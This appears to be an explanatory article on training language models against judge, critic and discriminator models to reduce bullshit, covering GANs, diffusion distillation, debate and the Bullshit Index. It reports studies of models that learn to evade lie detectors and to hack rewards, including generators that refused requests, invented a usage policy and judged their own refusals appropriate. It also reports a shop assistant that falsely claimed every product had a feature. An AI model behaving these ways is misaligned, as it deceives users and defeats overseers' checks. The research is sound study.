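# Training language models against critic models to detect and reduce bullshit

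## What it means to train one language model against another

In adversarial training of language models, one model's training signal comes from a second model that judges its output, attacks it or argues against it. A language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) and drawing one. It will write a fluent answer whether or not it has the facts, so some of its output is bullshit in the sense that goes back to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt: text, true or false, produced without regard for the truth. *The Nature of Bullshit*, an online lesson from The Bullshit Machines, uses this word instead of "hallucination" on the grounds that a model is doing what it was designed to do when it guesses confidently and invents a fact.

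The proposal is to have one model, the generator, write text while another, the judge, tries to detect bullshit in it. Training rewards the generator for getting past the judge and the judge for catching the generator, so that both improve. The hope is that the easiest way to get past a good judge is to stop bullshitting.

A contributor to an AI safety forum sketched a way to train a generator against a judge to reduce deception. The generator does tasks that carry a numerical score. Some are traps, where a deceptive answer scores higher than an honest one and the trap's writer knows which is which. The judge learns to detect deception on one set of traps. The generator trains on another set, where it receives its task score minus a penalty whenever the judge detects deception. Each round uses new traps so that the judge cannot memorise them, and the designer uses a separate set, kept out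 of training, to measure progress. The judge may also have access to the generator's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). Both models train at the same time, and the contributor could not find anyone who had tried this against deception.

Commenters on the proposal worried that a generator penalized only when the judge catches it could learn to deceive in ways the judge misses, instead of learning to stop deceiving. On the traps, undetected deception scores higher than honesty. Letting the judge look inside the generator doesn't remove the problem, since the generator may then learn internal states that merely look honest. The developer would be left with deception that the judge, the only available tool for measuring it, no longer detects.

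Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, set up nearly this incentive. They wrote about 65,000 prompts, each with a truthful and a deceptive response, and used 5 percent of them to train a lie detector, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The detector then helped label the rest. A lie it missed scored 2 points, a truthful response 1, and a lie it caught −1. When the training algorithm let the model try out its own answers, some models lied in more than 85 percent of their responses and evaded the detector, while others were honest. The outcome depended on how many lies the detector caught to begin with and how tightly training kept the model close to its honest starting point. An algorithm that learns only from a fixed set of response pairs, and so explores less, kept deception under 25 percent at realistic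 detection rates.

So the worry is sound, but the bad outcome depends on settings that a developer controls. The experiment also differs from the proposal in two ways. The detector stayed fixed, whereas the forum's judge would keep learning. And each lie directly contradicted something in the prompt, which is much easier to define than bullshit.

### Training on a judge's score

Reinforcement learning starts with a model that can already answer questions. The generator writes several answers to a prompt, the judge gives each a numerical score, and the training algorithm adjusts the generator's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This process repeats over many thousands of prompts. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the score applies to the whole response. The training signal therefore indicates only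 which answers did better, whereas ordinary fine-tuning provides the correct next word at each step.

Suppose that four answers to one question score 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), subtracts the group's mean (0.5) from each score and divides by the standard deviation (about 0.28). The best answer gets +1.4, the worst gets −1.4 and the middle two get 0. The sign determines whether training makes an answer more or less likely, and the size determines how strongly. The calculation depends only on the scores, not on whether the answers are true, so if a confident invention scored 0.9 and an honest "I don't know" scored 0.5, the update would make the invention more likely.

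Most recipes add a brake. Writing $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the answer, $r$ for the judge's score and $\pi$ for the generator's probabilities, training looks for

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}\right)$$

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the generator's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, left this term out because it brought them no improvement, while Cundy and Gleave found that it could determine whether a model became honest or evasive. The starting model probably explains much of this difference, since staying close to it guards against lying only if it was already honest.

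The score $r$ can come from three kinds of source. With human feedback, people read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a reward model learns from many such picks to put a single number $R$ on any answer. The usual formula ties the numbers to the picks:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{e^{R_a}}{e^{R_a}+e^{R_b}}$$

A one-point lead means that people prefer the answer 73 percent of the time. Cundy and Gleave gave an undetected lie this same lead over the truth. With AI feedback, a language model replaces the people and either picks between answers or scores them directly. This is far cheaper, and the generator now trains towards one model's approximation of what people value. The remaining source is an answer checker, which checks correctness without relying on a model's judgment, by comparing the last line of a solution with an answer key or running code against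 tests. Researchers call this approach reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards.

Where an answer checker exists, it is hard to beat as a way to reduce bullshit. But Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a checker of final answers doesn't reward the reasoning that led to them. A lucky guess with invented reasoning gets the same reward as a proof. Most writing also has no answer key, and Liu and colleagues observe that human or AI feedback remains the main way to train models when nobody can check an output directly.

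### Reward hacking

Each of these scores is a proxy for something else the developer wants. Reward hacking means raising the reward by exploiting errors in the judge while the intended quality stalls or falls. Lambert describes a typical curve in which score and quality rise together at first, then quality peaks and declines while the score keeps rising. This differs from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. A generator that hacks its judge may score just as well on new prompts, because what it has learnt about the judge applies to them too.

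*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It calls a stand-in reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. If the model may adopt any behaviour, including random mixtures of behaviours, two reward functions can meet this condition only if one of them is constant, meaning that it gives everything the same score and so cannot guide training. A developer therefore cannot expect to find a judge that is safe under unlimited optimisation, and the practical question is how much optimisation a given judge can withstand.

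Training against a judge can itself produce bullshit, as an experiment by Liu and colleagues shows. They trained small judges to copy the scores of a larger model, then trained generators on the small judges' scores. When the small judge scored without reasoning first, the generator's score from it kept rising while its score from the larger model began to fall. When the judges reasoned before scoring, the larger model gave the generators high scores too, but the generators had learnt to refuse the request, make up a usage policy that forbade it, and add an assessment declaring the refusal appropriate. On a creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, one such generator, with only 8 billion parameters, beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 percent of the time.

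Those judges were frozen, meaning that they didn't change while the generator trained. If a frozen judge accepts an invented policy once, it will keep accepting it. The natural remedy is to train the judge alongside the generator, so that it learns from the generator's latest outputs. The theory behind this approach comes from research on image generation.

### The generative adversarial network

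Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which went on to a long and mixed career in image generation. They compared the generator to counterfeiters and its opponent to the police. The opponent is a discriminator, a judge trained to tell reference examples from generated ones. Given an example $x$, it outputs $D(x)$, its estimate of the probability that $x$ is a reference. Let $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ be the probability of $x$ among the references and $p_{\text{gen}}(x)$ its probability in the generator's output. Both players then contend over one quantity:

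$$\min_{G}\max_{D}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log D(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{gen}}}\left[\log\left(1-D(x)\right)\right]$$

The first term is high when the discriminator $D$ assigns high probabilities to references, and the second is high when $D$ assigns low probabilities to generated examples. Training adjusts $D$ to increase the sum of the two terms and the generator $G$ to decrease it.

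What should a perfect discriminator answer? Hold the generator fixed and look at a single $x$. Its contribution to the sum is

$$p_{\text{ref}}(x)\log D(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x)\log\left(1-D(x)\right)$$

Differentiating with respect to $D(x)$ and setting the result to zero gives $p_{\text{ref}}/D = p_{\text{gen}}/(1-D)$. The expression is concave in $D$, so the solution is a maximum:

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)+p_{\text{gen}}(x)}$$

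Suppose a discriminator can only check whether a text contains a stock phrase such as "studies have shown", which appears in 2% of the references and 6% of the generator's texts. Given equal numbers of each, its best estimate of the probability that a text with the phrase is a reference is 0.02/0.08, or 0.25. For a text without the phrase, the estimate is 0.98/1.92, or about 0.51. The generator scores better by leaving the phrase out, so it uses the phrase less. If its use falls too far, say to 1%, a text with the phrase scores 0.02/0.03, or about 0.67, and the generator starts using it more again. Its use settles at the same rate as in the references, whether or not any studies support the claims.

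The same holds for whole texts. When the discriminator is perfect, the generator minimises $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between references and output, a measure of difference that is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Goodfellow and colleagues thus proved that the game has a single optimum, at which $p_{\text{gen}} = p_{\text{ref}}$ and the discriminator assigns every text a probability of one half of being a reference.

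Text that is indistinguishable from the references is true only as often as the references are. Suppose that 10 percent of reference statements are false, but only 4 percent of the generator's are. A discriminator that could recognise falsehood would score false statements at 0.10/0.14, about 0.71, and true ones at 0.90/1.86, about 0.48, so it would reward the generator for making more false statements. If the discriminator cannot recognise falsehood, it has no effect on the generator's error rate, which can then drift away from that of the references. Imitation can therefore eliminate bullshit only if the references are free of it and the discriminator is good enough to detect it in the output.

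Another limitation is that the proof concerns an ideal game, in which the players have unlimited capacity and the discriminator reaches its best answer before each move of the generator. Real training alternates small steps between two finite networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states that the result does not establish that such training is stable, or that the discriminator always gives the generator a useful direction to move in.

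Text also requires a different training method. An image generator can be corrected directly, using derivatives computed back through the discriminator. This doesn't work for a language model because it picks discrete tokens one after another, which breaks the chain of derivatives. The discriminator's output is therefore used as a score for reinforcement learning, as described earlier.

### Three games and what each one pays for

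*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) applies the GAN setup to language models in this way. The judge reads a prompt and an answer, but not the generator's reasoning, and outputs A for a reference answer or B for a generated one. If the answer is in the right format, the generator's whole reward is the probability the judge assigns to A. The judge and the generator train together.

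A different game adds a critic, a model that writes objections for a person or another system to judge. In *RLAC* (2025), short for "reinforcement learning with adversarial critic", the generator might write a short biography. The critic picks out one claim that is likely to be wrong, and an external validator looks it up. The result decides which of the two models gets the point.

Debate also uses a critic, but no one looks anything up. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two models argue in front of a human judge, each trying to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the generator solves a mathematics problem, the critic attacks the solution, and a weaker, frozen language model votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. If six votes go to the generator, it gets a reward of 0.75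 and the critic gets 0.25.

| Game | The generator earns | Its opponent earns | Does truth pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating references (Bou and colleagues) | The judge's probability that the answer is a reference | The judge improves its score by telling references from generated answers | Only through the judge's opinion, and only as far as the references are true |
| Facing a checked critic (*RLAC*) | 1 if the fact named by the critic passes the check, otherwise 0 | The critic gets 1 if that fact fails, otherwise 0 | Directly, for the fact in question |
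| Debate (Kenton and colleagues) | *r*, the share of the judge's votes in its favour | The critic gets 1 − *r* | Only through the judge's opinion |

The validator for biographies in *RLAC* relies on Wikipedia, so the generator is rewarded for agreeing with Wikipedia rather than directly for being truthful. The validator also checks only one fact at a time. A biography with three false claims gets the full reward if the critic picks a true one, so the generator's honesty depends on how well the critic picks out false claims.

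*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) ties reward to truth more firmly, but it requires an answer key for every training problem. The judge is a verifier, a model trained to predict whether a solution is correct. The generator is rewarded in its "helpful" role for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in its "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that convince it. The answer key determines which solutions are correct. In the helpful role, a correct solution with a low verifier score still earns more reward than an incorrect one with a high score, so persuasiveness only affects how correct solutions rank against each other.

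Debate training does not use an answer key. Kenton and colleagues had one, but used it only to measure the results, because debate is meant for problems without one. Irving and colleagues' proposal relies instead on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, debate rewards telling the truth. They regard the claim as an empirical question, to be settled separately for each kind of judge and problem.

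The forum's deception detector is a hybrid because the judge learns from traps whose honest answers are known, while the generator learns only from the judge's verdicts. On the traps, the designer could skip the judge and penalise the generator directly using the answer key. The judge is useful on all the other tasks, which have no answer key, but its verdicts there are hard to check.

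## What happened to adversarial training in image generation

Diffusion models have largely displaced GANs in image generation, but developers still use an adversarial loss to finish diffusion models and make them faster. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image is left. *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives three practical reasons for the switch from GANs: diffusion models train more stably, cover more of the variety in the references, and give users more flexible control.

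### Mode collapse and unstable training

GAN training often fails to reach its theoretical endpoint, where the generator's output matches the references. One common failure is mode collapse, where the generator produces very little variety, or in the extreme case, the same image every time. In a related failure, mode dropping, it leaves out whole categories of reference images.

*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) attributes both failures to the way a standard discriminator scores each image on its own. If a single boundary separates reference images from generated ones, the generator can succeed by pushing all its images just past that boundary, and nothing rewards it for spreading them out. On StackedMNIST, a test set with 1,000 equally common kinds of image, the 2015 design DCGAN produced only 99 of the kinds, and the much stronger StyleGAN2 produced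 940.

The other failure is that the two networks chase each other without settling. Suppose that every reference is the number 0 and the generator always outputs a single number $\theta$. The discriminator gives any number $x$ the score $\psi x$, so all it can adjust is the slope $\psi$. It changes the slope to lower the generator's score, while the generator moves $\theta$ to raise it. With steps of size $\eta$, one round of training is

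$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\psi, \qquad \psi \leftarrow \psi - \eta\theta$$

Starting from $\theta = 1$, the slope turns negative and pushes $\theta$ down towards 0. The slope is still negative when $\theta$ reaches 0, so $\theta$ continues below 0. The quantity $\theta^2 + \psi^2$ grows by a factor of $1 + \eta^2$ every round, so the swings get wider. With $\eta = 0.1$, they are about 64 percent wider after 100 rounds.

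A common remedy is to penalise any slope in the discriminator. Adding a penalty of $\frac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$ changes the second update to $\psi \leftarrow \psi - \eta(\theta + \gamma\psi)$. With $\gamma = 1$, the swings shrink by about 5 percent a round and $\theta$ settles at 0. Image GANs use the same penalty, applied to the gradient of the discriminator's score with respect to the pixels.

Goodfellow told Le Random, a digital-art site, that people initially objected to his idea because training one neural network was hard enough without training a second one inside the loop. He called the objection fair and said it explains much of why GANs are no longer the state of the art.

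### Learning to remove noise

A diffusion model has no opponent. To make a training example, the developer takes a reference image $x$, draws random noise $\epsilon$ and mixes the two:

$$x_t = \alpha_t x + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

The noise level $t$ sets the proportions of image and noise in $x_t$. The model receives $x_t$ and $t$ and outputs an estimate $\hat{\epsilon}$ of the noise, and its loss is the squared error $\|\hat{\epsilon} - \epsilon\|^2$. For example, a pixel with value 0.8 and noise of −0.5, mixed in proportions of 0.6 and 0.8, becomes 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.08. If the model estimates the noise as −0.3, the loss is 0.04, and the estimate implies a clean pixel of (0.08 + 0.8 × 0.3)/0.6, or about 0.53. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly estimates the noise, removing a little each time.

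A diffusion model learns to predict the noise that the developer added to each training image, so the right answer stays the same however good the model becomes. Training also discourages the model from leaving out a category, because a model that hadn't learned about horses would make large errors on every horse in the training set. But diffusion is slower. The original method took 1,000 passes through the network to make an image, while a GAN takes one.

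Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, compared their diffusion model with BigGAN-deep, then the leading GAN on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far apart real and generated images are in the features an image-recognition network extracts from them, so lower scores are better. The diffusion model scored 2.97 against BigGAN-deep's 6.02 at 128 pixels, 4.59 against 6.95 at 256, and 7.72 against 8.43 at 512. The difference was larger in variety, measured by recall, the share of real images that fall within the range of a model's output. At 256 pixels, the diffusion model's recall was 0.52 and BigGAN-deep's was 0.28.

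The diffusion model needed a second network to get these scores. Without it, the model's FID at 256 pixels was 10.94, worse than BigGAN-deep's. The second network was a classifier that recognises what a noisy image shows, and its gradients nudged each denoising step towards the requested category. Unlike a discriminator, it stayed fixed and played no part in training the diffusion model. Making its influence ten times stronger still reduced variety, cutting recall from 0.52 to 0.32.

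### Were GANs beaten or abandoned?

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued in late 2022 that researchers had dropped GANs without showing that they fail at scale. *GANs Didn't Fail, They Were Abandoned* points out that papers calling GANs unstable mostly cited old experiments on small datasets. BigGAN became more stable when its developers moved from about 1 million training images to 300 million. Tensorfork, an informal group that included Gwern, trained GANs on a mixture of about 110 million images, and training did not collapse. Gwern asked other researchers for examples of large GANs that had diverged and received none. In Gwern's view, GANs lost out largely by accident, because the people who had been scaling them up moved on to other problems.

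The Tensorfork runs suggest that a large GAN can train stably, but they don't show whether its image quality would have matched a diffusion model's. A software bug held back the group's version of BigGAN, and training stopped well short of convergence.

Huang and colleagues went after the instability directly. Their loss compares a reference $x$ with a generated image $\tilde{x}$, where $s$ is the discriminator's raw score:

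$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{e^{s(x)}}{e^{s(x)}+e^{s(\tilde{x})}}\right]$$

The discriminator tries to increase this quantity and the generator tries to decrease it. Reward models use the same fraction to fit human preferences between two answers. Because the loss compares each generated image with a reference, it keeps a boundary near every reference, so the generator can no longer succeed by crowding its images past a single boundary. Huang and colleagues also applied the slope penalty to both the references and the generated images.

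Both changes mattered on StackedMNIST. With only the penalty on references, training diverged with either loss. With both penalties, the standard loss trained stably but produced only 693 of the 1,000 kinds of image, while the new loss produced all of them. On 256-pixel face photographs from FFHQ, Huang and colleagues' 2024 workshop version reported an FID of 2.77, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2, and the 2025 version improved this to 2.75. On ImageNet at 64 pixels, the new GAN reached an FID of 2.09 in one pass, while a strong diffusion model reached 2.23 in 79 passes. The GAN's recall was slightly lower than many diffusion models', at 0.59 against about 0.63.

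So GANs don't have to be unstable or lose much variety, at least on small images. Huang and colleagues did not test large text-to-image models, but other researchers built large text-to-image GANs in 2023. According to Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion*, those GANs compete with diffusion on sharpness and speed but trail it on variety and on following the prompt. This suggests that diffusion won at least partly on merit, even if instability was a weaker reason than many papers implied.

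### How the adversarial loss came back

Diffusion models are slow, and skipping steps makes their images blurry because the models are trained to minimise squared error. Pure noise is compatible with countless images, and the guess with the lowest expected squared error is their average, which is blurry. The model can sharpen this first guess over many small steps, but not in a single step. A discriminator penalises the blur because blurry images are easy to distinguish from sharp reference images.

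Adversarial distillation uses this to build fast generators. The generator starts as a copy of a trained diffusion model and learns to satisfy a discriminator in one or a few steps. Most methods combine the adversarial loss with others, but *ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) used it alone to turn SDXL, a text-to-image model, into a one-step generator. The generator reached an FID of 11.03, against 19.29 for the original many-step model and 19.01 for DMD2, a well-known one-step method. The reported checkpoint was the one with the best FID, which makes the result look somewhat better than it should. FID is also a poor measure of which images people like. Hyper-SDXL, another one-step model, had a far worse FID of 33.66 but did better on two scores that predict human preference.

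Video and audio developers use the same approach. Kandinsky Lab's *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025) describes video models that went from 100 passes to 16 through two other kinds of distillation followed by adversarial training. Side-by-side human comparisons showed no loss of visual quality. In *Stable Audio 3*, Evans, Parker and colleagues (2026) begin with ordinary diffusion-style training, add a short distillation stage and finish with adversarial training. Their largest model generates over six minutes of audio in 1.8 seconds.

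### One recipe, step by step

Chen and Song (2026), in *Bringing Adversarial Loss to the Text Stream of Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, built a one- and two-step image generator called NitroFusion2. Their training loop has the usual parts of a modern recipe:

1. Take Z-Image-Turbo, a diffusion model with 6 billion parameters that normally uses eight steps. One copy becomes the generator. A second, frozen copy becomes the backbone of the discriminator, and small trainable networks called heads read its internal states.
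2. Collect references. Chen and Song used 100,000 images that Z-Image-Turbo itself had made in twelve steps.
3. Have the generator produce an image $\hat{x}$ from noise and a prompt.
4. Add noise to both the reference $x$ and the generated image, at the same level $t$: $x_t = (1-t)x + t\epsilon$ and $\hat{x}_t = (1-t)\hat{x} + t\epsilon$.
5. Let the heads give each noisy image a score $\ell$, and update them to reduce the hinge loss below.
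6. Update the generator to raise $\ell(\hat{x}_t)$, leaving the discriminator unchanged. Then return to step 3.

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\,1-\ell(x_t))\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\,1+\ell(\hat{x}_t))\right]$$

The hinge loss is zero for easy cases, so training concentrates on images near the boundary. Before halving, a reference that scores 1.4 adds nothing to the loss, one that scores 0.3 adds 0.7, and a generated image that scores −0.2 adds 0.8.

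The noise in step 4 suits the backbone, which learnt from noisy images. It also makes the discriminator's task harder. Mao and colleagues explain that when references and generated images don't overlap, a discriminator can separate them without giving the generator any useful direction. Noise makes the two sets overlap. Chen and Song supplement the adversarial loss with a small regression term that pulls the generator towards the reference image.

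NitroFusion2's own contribution is to vary what the discriminator checks. At each step, the discriminator receives either a full caption or a description of one aspect of the image, such as its lettering, objects or style. On a test of rendering long English text, NitroFusion2 scored 43.3 in one step, while Z-Image-Turbo scored 11.7 in one step and 91.7 in its usual eight. On GenEval, which checks objects, counts, colours and positions, NitroFusion2 scored 75.9 in one step, while Z-Image-Turbo scored 57.1 in one step and 75.0 in eight. Most of the benefit came at one step. With two steps, the gain in lettering was small and Z-Image-Turbo did better on GenEval.

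Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation via Teacher-Aligned End-to-End Distillation*, compared real photographs with generated images as references, using the same base model. Real images led to conspicuous artifacts, while images from the eight-step model gave clean results. Their explanation is that a discriminator can tell photographs from diffusion output by texture statistics that have little to do with quality, which leaves less pressure on it to learn about more useful flaws. Real images can still work, since Li and colleagues trained successfully on 500,000 of them, possibly because their discriminator used features from DINOv3, a frozen image-recognition network.

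### With and without the adversarial loss

Lin and colleagues used the adversarial loss to improve quality without reducing the number of steps. They further trained four already trained models, each with and without a discriminator, from the same starting point and on the same data. All runs kept the model's original diffusion loss. DeCo and PixelGen generate pixels directly, while SANA and PixArt-α generate a compressed code that a frozen decoder turns into pixels.

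| Model and what the discriminator reads | FID without → with | Recall without → with | Prompt-following score without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeCo, pixels | 33.27 → 28.59 | 0.361 → 0.406 | 81.6 → 83.3 |
| SANA, compressed code | 36.58 → 36.24 | 0.340 → 0.325 | 83.6 → 83.4 |
| SANA, decoded pixels | 36.58 → 40.95 | 0.340 → 0.219 | 83.6 → 79.7 |
| PixArt-α, compressed code | 33.70 → 35.08 | 0.433 → 0.425 | 73.3 → 75.5 |
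| PixArt-α, decoded pixels | 33.70 → 34.25 | 0.433 → 0.188 | 73.3 → 72.1 |

DeCo improved on all three measures, and PixelGen's recall and prompt-following score rose too. Recall rose despite adversarial training's reputation for reducing variety. For SANA and PixArt-α, gains on one measure came with losses on another, and recall fell in every case.

DeCo's images originally had too little fine detail, and training against the discriminator added it. A standard measure of how quickly detail fades at finer scales fell from 2.59 to 2.24, close to the 2.19 of real photographs. Ordinary sharpening, tuned to add the same amount of detail, improved FID only to 32.3. The images were no closer to the training set than before, so the added detail did not come from copying. With PixArt-α, the frozen decoder weakened changes to fine detail by a factor of 3.5 to 11, so the generator could do little to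 fix the flaws the discriminator detected.

The choice of discriminator also mattered. Discriminators trained from scratch left DeCo's FID between 32.5 and 33.5, hardly better than using no discriminator. Discriminators with frozen, pretrained image-recognition networks as backbones lowered it to between 28.6 and 31.0.

### What carries over to text

Early image GANs had to learn everything through adversarial training. A developer who trains a language model against a judge today starts much closer to DeCo, with a model that already does most of the job. The adversarial stage then only has to correct what earlier training got wrong, and a loss term that penalizes moving far from the starting model can help preserve the rest. The judge can also start from a pretrained model, which made a large difference for images.

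Some of the failures carry over to text as well. A judge of text could rely on sentence length or favourite phrases, just as an image discriminator relies on texture. A judge trained alongside the generator can also stop being a useful guide to quality. In ROAD, the discriminator receives image features through a random mixing of them. When Li and colleagues kept one mixing throughout, image quality improved at first and later declined, although the discriminator still separated real from generated images by a wide margin. With a freshly drawn mixing, that margin vanished. The margin had depended on the particular mixing used in training and did not reveal the decline in quality. Redrawing the mixing every 5,000 steps improved the best FID from 14.54 to 12.08.

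Other parts of the recipe are harder to apply to text. A judge of text usually supplies only a score, not a gradient. Adding noise is also riskier, because a slightly noisy picture of a horse still shows a horse, but changing one word in a sentence can turn a true claim into a false one.

The biggest difference is that blur is visible in the image itself. Anyone can look at DeCo's output and see whether it has become sharper, even when an automatic score is wrong. Lin and colleagues found that TOPIQ, a widely used measure of image quality, gave real photographs a score of 0.57 but gave DeCo's images 0.71 before adversarial training and 0.77 after. They could tell the scores were wrong because they knew which images were photographs. If a judge of text scores confident, made-up answers above accurate ones, people may not notice by reading the answers. One of NitroFusion2's sample images is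 a book cover for *The Old Man and the Sea*, with Ernest Hemingway's name in crisp letters. The discriminator helped make the letters legible, but it would have done the same for the wrong author's name if the reference had included it.

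## Deciding what the judge should detect

Before training a judge, a developer has to decide which faults it should detect. False statements, lies, guesses presented as fact and stock phrases are different faults, and a judge that detects one of them may miss the rest.

### Lying, bullshitting and being wrong

Frankfurt's 1986 essay *On Bullshit* distinguishes bullshit from lying. Liars have to pay attention to the truth because they want to lead someone away from it, whereas bullshitters want to make an impression and don't care whether what they say is true. *The Polite Liar* (2025), which applies Frankfurt's ideas to language models, quotes his view that bullshit is "a greater enemy of the truth than lies are".

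Writers disagree about whether a language model can bullshit in this sense. The biologists Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu hold that models have no beliefs in any meaningful sense, and attribute the bullshit to their designers' intentions. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) treats the outcomes a model pursues as its effective intent and its internal picture of the world as its effective belief. *The Polite Liar* avoids the question by defining bullshit by how text is produced. On its account, any process that rewards assertions for being convincing, regardless of their accuracy, will produce bullshit. By that definition, a generator rewarded only according to the opinion of a judge that can't tell true from false is producing bullshit even when most of its statements are true.

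One of Liang and colleagues' test conversations shows how the judge's possible targets differ. A shopper asks an AI shop assistant for a microwave with a quick-start button. The assistant's private product data list the button as a feature of two microwaves and as unspecified for the third. After training on human feedback, the assistant claimed that all three had the button and recommended the third, which was the cheapest.

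- A judge of **false claims** needs to know whether the third oven really has the button. If it does, the judge has no complaint.
- A judge of **claims the model doesn't believe** has no complaint either way, since nothing suggests that the assistant thought the button was missing.
- A judge of **indifference to truth** should object in both cases, because the assistant had no grounds for the claim and made it anyway.
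- A judge of **machine-written text** might react to the assistant's chatty opening about what a convenient feature the button is. It would accept the same claim from a generator that had learnt to sound like a person.

If the product data had wrongly listed the button and the assistant had repeated the error in good faith, only the judge that detects false claims would have had reason to flag the substance of the response.

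The second target, knowing falsehoods, has the most precise definition. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on detecting sabotage, a response contains a knowing falsehood if it asserts at least one statement that the model believes is false, given the preceding context. By design, the definition does not require deceptive intent or cover statements that are true but misleading.

### The Bullshit Index

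Liang and colleagues designed their Bullshit Index to measure indifference. It compares what a model believes with what it tells people, over many statements. For each statement, $p$ is the probability that the model gives to its being true, and $y$ is 1 if the model tells the user that it is true and 0 if the model says that it is false. The index is

$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

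where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the model's average beliefs in the statements it called true and false, $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of all its beliefs, and $q$ is the share of statements it called true. The quantity $r$ is a correlation, so it runs from −1 to 1.

To find $p$ for the shop's products, they asked the model separately whether a given option had a given feature. The model had to answer with a single digit, 1 for yes or 2 for no, and $p$ is the probability it gave to "1" as its first token. Another language model read the original conversation and recorded what the assistant had claimed.

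Suppose four models all give the same four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The standard deviation of these probabilities is about 0.316. A sincere model calls the first two statements true and the other two false. Its average belief is 0.8 for the statements it calls true and 0.2 for those it calls false, so $r$ is (0.6/0.316) × 0.5, or about 0.95.

| Model | Statements it calls true | *r* | Bullshit Index |
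|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Indifferent | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lying | 0.3 and 0.1 | −0.95 | 0.05 |
| Overselling | 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The liar and the sincere model get the same low index, as Frankfurt's distinction requires, and only the sign of $r$ separates them. The overselling model is a more awkward case, because its index is fairly low even though it asserts something it considers 70 percent likely to be false. Its claims still broadly follow its beliefs. A model that called every statement true would have no index, since there would be no $\mu_0$ to calculate. This is a serious gap, because a shop assistant that says yes to everything is a clear case of bullshit.

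The index also can't be used directly as a reward, because it is a correlation computed across many answers. A developer can use it to assess a generator after training, but the judge needs a measure that works on a single answer, such as the gap between how firmly the generator stated a claim and the probability it assigned to that claim.

### What training on human feedback did

Liang and colleagues tested two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, on 3,600 shopping scenarios before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. The cheapest product had the feature the shopper wanted in a third of the scenarios and lacked it in another third. In the remaining third, the product data didn't include this information.

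When the data showed that the feature was missing, the share of Llama-3-8b's responses that described it as present rose from 11.8 percent before training to 67.9 percent after. When the data didn't show whether the feature was present, the share rose from 20.9 to 84.5 percent. Llama-2-7b changed in much the same way. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285, and more than 80 percent of the trained model's responses received the top satisfaction rating.

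These are old models, and their training rewarded them for pleasing the shopper immediately. Other kinds of human feedback may do less damage. But the incentive is similar to a generator's when its judge responds to confidence and has no access to the facts.

### Does the index capture belief?

The probability of the digit "1" is weak evidence of what a model believes. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that token probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty, and that the index currently suits only fairly simple assistant tasks. Their question about products also doesn't let the model answer "I don't know", although that was the right answer in a third of the scenarios.

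This objection doesn't apply to their main result, which doesn't rely on a measure of belief. They controlled the product data, so they could compare the assistant's claims directly with what it had read. The association between the two, measured by Cramér's V on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.575 before training to 0.269 after.

The index is less reliable for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, which scored 0.952 and 0.987, close to the maximum. Those scores come only from scenarios whose prompt told the model about a weakness, for instance that an investment fund was risky. The index compared whether the model believed in the weakness with whether it disclosed it. A model that has just read that a fund is risky should believe it nearly every time. If its beliefs hardly vary, there is little variation for its disclosures to correlate with, and the index can come out near 1 even for a model that usually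 discloses the weakness.

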